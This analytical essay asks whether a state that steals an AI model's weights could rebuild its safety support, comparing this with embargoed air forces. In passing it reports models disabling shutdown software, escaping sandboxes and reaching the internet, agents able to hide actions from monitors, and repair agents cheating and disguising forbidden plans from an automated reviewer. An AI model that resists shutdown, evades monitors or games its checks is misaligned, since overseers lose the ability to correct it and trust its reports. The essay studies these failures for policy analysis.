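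Official claims are biased in predictable ways. South African, Iranian and Russian officials all overstated their countries' self-sufficiency, and each government had a reason to tell its enemies that the embargo had failed. Opponents have the opposite motive, as Ukraine did when it belittled Russia's efforts to make engines. Nobody knows which side has exaggerated more, so averaging their claims does not produce a reliable figure.

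A state's attempts to buy equipment, such as gas turbines for Iran or air-defence upgrades for Iraq, are better evidence of how far it has recovered than its officials' statements. Outside researchers also tend to be more cautious than governments. SIPRI, for example, credits South Africa with only "a degree of self-sufficiency".

The cost of each machine is even harder to establish. *Sanctions Sans Commitment* (Cortright, Lopez and Gerber, 2002) argues that an embargo forces a government to pay a premium for weapons, and counts the premium as a sign that the embargo is having an effect. The clearest estimate of the premium is the former contractor's view that a Cheetah cost well over twice as much as a new Mirage 2000. Lower yields appear to raise costs at Chinese chip factories in a similar way.

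Some of the extra cost has causes other than the embargo. Gilli and Gilli cite Japan's F-2, a fighter based on the American F-16. It cost at least twice as much as the F-16C and performed no better, although Japan faced no embargo and had decades of American cooperation. This suggests that much of the Cheetah's high price came from developing and building a small number of aircraft at home, and that smugglers' premiums may have been the smaller part. There appear to be no audited accounts to settle this for the Cheetah or for Iran's rebuilt fighters.

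## Could a state with a stolen AI model rebuild its safety support?

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product, whereas Israel had to turn its stolen drawings into engines. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the security researcher says the thief might still have to work out how the developer arranged the model, and would need people who know how to run it. He considers these problems small compared with producing the weights.

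The developer keeps its filters, its monitoring and the staff who run them. But it can't see what people do with the stolen copy, and Nevo points out that further training can remove limits the developer built into the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a similar loss with open-weight models. Once developers publish the weights for anyone to download, they permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model. A state that keeps a stolen copy to itself has more control than those developers, because it owns the computers the model runs on and could build its own filters and monitors.

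The evidence on whether such a state would succeed is indirect. In September 2026 American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had been copying American models, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The companies had collected billions of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) from the models' answers and used them to train their own models, rather than stealing weights. This technique, distillation, copies some of a model's abilities but leaves the copier to do its own safety training. The nearest evidence on stolen weights therefore comes from open-weight models, retraining experiments, and accidents at companies that had full safety support.

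### The six parts of safety support

A thief would recover some parts of safety support much sooner than others. The last column of the table gives the most similar stage in an embargoed air force's recovery.

| Part | What others have published | What needs staff or private data | Nearest stage of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the weights | Many training methods | The developer's training data and the reasons for its choices | Kept running, on what the thief took |
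| Filters on requests and answers | The general approach | Examples of real misuse, and people to adjust the filters | Parts made at home |
| Monitoring of use | Research designs for monitors | Records of normal use, and people to judge alerts | Overhauled at home |
| Test suites and known faults | Public tests and an open-source audit tool | Private tests and records of past failures | Overhauled at home |
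| Incident response | Notices about flaws in common software | Investigators, contacts and the authority to stop the model | None; closest to a maker's safety notices |
| Retraining | Methods, code and some data | Engineers, computing power and a way to check the result | Upgraded |

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes the limits trained into a model from the filters around it. CAISI measured the capabilities of American models without their filters so that they would refuse fewer tasks. A stolen model would at first be in roughly the same condition, with its trained limits intact but its filters missing. Some of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into those to allow and those to block. A capable laboratory could build a classifier, but it would need realistic examples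 of misuse to train it on. The model's developer probably has the best examples, because millions of people use its service and some try to abuse it.

Rebuilding all of the lost safety support would not make the model completely safe. When the UK government announced AISI's first trends report, it said that developers' safeguards were improving but that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

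Monitoring depends heavily on people who can recognise abnormal behaviour. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Beijing model-testing company Fangcun AI, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that an agent can do harm at any point in a task, so training alone cannot make it safe. Even a leading developer's monitoring can have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

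Anyone can download many of the tests that researchers use, but CAISI keeps some of its own private, including a set of 30 requests for help with hacking and sabotage. Private tests are useful because developers cannot tune a model to pass them. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A thief who relied on public safety tests might overrate a stolen model in the same way. The thief would also lack the original developer's knowledge of which faults it found and corrected before release, because that knowledge does not come with the weights. It is similar to the production records that General Electric searched after the O'Hare fire.

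Incident response would be the hardest part to rebuild in secret. By October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and Brotli's developers had released corrected versions. A state with a stolen model could install the corrected Brotli, but it would miss whatever OpenAI told only its staff and the affected organisations. The state could also hardly warn a foreign hospital that the model had broken into the hospital's computers without giving away the theft.

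### The case for a fast recovery

The strongest evidence for a fast recovery concerns retraining. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned AI agents to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's limits).

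Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score from several safety tests. It then tried again, and could read the other agents' results. The experimenters kept another test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved the hidden test score and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

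Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven faults they chose, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a state short of safety researchers could cheaply use agents to make up for some of the shortage.

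In a later experiment that was closer to a thief's situation, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for the corresponding stage of training Llama 2, an older model.

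The 65 per cent probably overstates the agent's success, because the agent was working to raise its score on the same audit. The early version had already received some safety training, and the experimenters had Anthropic's own model and help from its staff. A thief who copied the released Opus 4.8 would already have the behaviour that scored 72 per cent. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a thief who has since trained the stolen model for a new purpose, damaged its safety and wants to repair it.

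China has laboratories that could attempt this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. Engineers who can train such a model can presumably retrain a stolen one. Richard Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese authorities also began building a safety test for AI models in July, covering problems such as data leaks and false statements. In the earlier cases, the best-supported cause of a fast recovery was relevant experience before the cut-off, and these laboratories have a lot of it.

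Software also avoids the production problem that held back most embargoed states, including Russia with its helicopter engines. Once engineers have a safer version of a model, they can copy it exactly to every computer that runs the old one, without needing alloys or forges.

### The case for a slow recovery, or none

The agents in these experiments could work quickly because somebody had already defined each fault and written a test for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults have no such tests. Other faults may appear only after an agent has been working for days, so each attempt to correct one would take much longer than half an hour. Embargoed air forces had the same difficulty with rare engine faults.

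Automation may also hide mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could go wrong even without deliberate sabotage by the AI or a failure to find a solution. Much safety research is hard to check, so AI researchers could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then believe an unsafe model was safe. This objection carries more weight for deciding whether a model is safe to use at all than for the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, because they used fixed tests to judge whether a method had worked.

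A thief would also have to watch the agents doing the repairs. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt, but they warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

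Secrecy would cut a stolen model off from the people who usually find its faults. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on a single online platform in the week after its release in October 2026. Fangcun tested it through DeepSeek's public service. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its internal systems. A government that had stolen a model would be reluctant to invite outside testers and would probably limit the model to a few trusted users, who would use it too little for uncommon failures to show up.

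Even well-resourced developers had to stop work in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The measures it described included more secure research environments and closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act.

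In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, and some of these let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

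A state that only ran the stolen model would avoid the dangers of training a new one. It would still face the dangers of agents with access to computer networks, and it might well have stolen the model to use it that way. OpenAI closed its gaps in 11 days, but it had engineers who had built the systems, monitors already in place, its own agents to search for weaknesses, and managers willing to stop. A secret programme in a hurry, perhaps during a war, might have none of these.

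### Safety work by other developers

Tests of Chinese models give some idea of what laboratories outside the leading American companies can do, though the results reflect developers' choices as well as their abilities.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop attacks on software step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

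The comparison with American models is not quite even. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users face, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may have around its service. Some of the gap could therefore come from the filters rather than the training. Testing without the developer's filters is still the fair test for an open-weight or stolen model, because anyone who has the weights can run it without the developer's service.

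Other evaluations have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint UK and US government tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests. CAISI had earlier found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models. A Just Security article summarizing five CAISI reports calls Chinese safeguards consistently weak and notes that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The article's author wants the United States to weaken China's AI developers, and CAISI is a US government body, so evidence from Chinese testers is a useful check.

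Fangcun ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier DeepSeek versions in several respects, including its response to scenarios involving blackmail, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But after a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials. This fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A single instruction thus removed most of the problem, but only an operator who knew to give it would benefit. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

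Leading Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately, and many of the releases were presumably minor or early models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese companies test, but it does show that a laboratory repairing a stolen model could learn little from their published results.

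### Capacity and will

A developer's safeguards may be weak because it could not build better ones or because it saw no need to. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot could evidently train firm limits into a model, and it applied them where the Chinese government cares most. The result shows that a model can lack limits even when its developer has the skill to train them, although limits on political speech may be easier to train than limits on hacking, where harmless and harmful requests look alike.

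Chinese companies also changed course quickly when their government signalled that it wanted them to. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive hacking ability, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest model. These changes came within weeks of the proposal, though the companies may have begun the work before it was announced.

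The same episode suggests that a government that stole a model for its hacking skills would have no reason to rebuild limits on hacking, and would more likely remove those that came with the weights. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson said that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. An export ban keeps that ability from foreigners while preserving it at home.

A state with a stolen model would have a much stronger reason to keep it under control than to stop it from harming others. The state gains nothing from an agent that deletes its files, escapes onto the internet or follows instructions hidden in an enemy's email. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this distinction. The model resisted every publicly available hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions in an agent's emails or documents to turn it against its user. Yet it never refused to help develop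 attacks on other people's software. Z.ai, the model's developer, had a commercial reason to work harder on preventing hijacking, because hijacking harms its own customers. This is only one model, and a single evaluation cannot establish the company's motives. But a state with a stolen model seems likely to restore the safeguards that protect itself well before those that protect everyone else.

An embargoed air force was less free to go without safety support than a state with a stolen AI model would be. A cracked turbine disk threatened the air force's own pilots first, so most of the manufacturer's safety advice served the state's interest as well as the public's. But much of an AI developer's safety support protects people whom a hostile state might want to harm.

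### Recovery time and useful life

A stolen model does not wear out, so it needs no equivalent of replacement disks. Its weights change only if somebody trains it further. But the copy will not receive the corrections that the original developer makes in later versions. If the thief trains it further, perhaps to make it better at hacking, the results of earlier safety tests no longer apply. Iraq had the same problem when it put a new fuel into a Soviet missile engine. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks, so the thief would have to repeat the safety tests after each change.

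A stolen model also loses its advantage quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and in July CAISI's comparisons included Opus 4.8. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in April, and its later results put GLM-5.2, also Chinese, about six months behind. A state that stole a leading American model at its release might therefore have an equally good model from its own laboratories within six to eight months.

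The Cheetah had a much longer working life. It appeared nine years after the mandatory embargo on South Africa and served for 22 years, so recovery took 29 per cent of the 31 years between the embargo and the aircraft's retirement. The same share would be about ten weeks for a model with an eight-month lead, and between seven and eight weeks for one with a six-month lead.

A 60-hour retraining like the one Chen and colleagues tried would fit easily into ten weeks. But India took 32 months to recover its flight-control testing, four times as long as the entire eight-month lead. Setting up filters, a monitoring team and a set of private tests would probably take somewhere between the two, depending on how many suitable people the state already had.

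This comparison is rough because CAISI's estimates depend on its choice of tests, and a spy might copy a model months before its release. A model can also remain useful long after others overtake it, as the Cheetah kept flying after better fighters appeared. Staff who learned to monitor and repair one stolen model could use those skills on the next, or on their own country's models, so a state with its own AI industry might find the skills more useful than the copy.

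The short lead still gives the thief a reason not to wait for safety work. Unlike the Cheetah or India's fighter, a stolen model works on the first day. If safety work took ten weeks, waiting for it would use up more than a quarter of an eight-month lead.
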